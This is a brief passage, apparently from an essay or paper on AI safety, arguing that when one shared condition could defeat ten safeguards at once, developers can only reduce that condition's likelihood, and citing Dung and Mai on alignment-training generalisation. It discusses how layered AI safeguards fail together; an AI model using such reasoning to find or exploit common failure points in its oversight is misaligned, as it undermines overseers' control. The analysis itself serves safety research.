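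A developer who can't find a safeguard that withstands the shared condition can only try to make the condition less likely, as nuclear engineers do with pressure vessel failure. Dung and Mai consider generalisation from alignment training one of the most pressing research areas in AI safety. If such research reduced the chance of the shared condition from 1% to 0.1%, the joint failure rate of the ten safeguards would fall tenfold.
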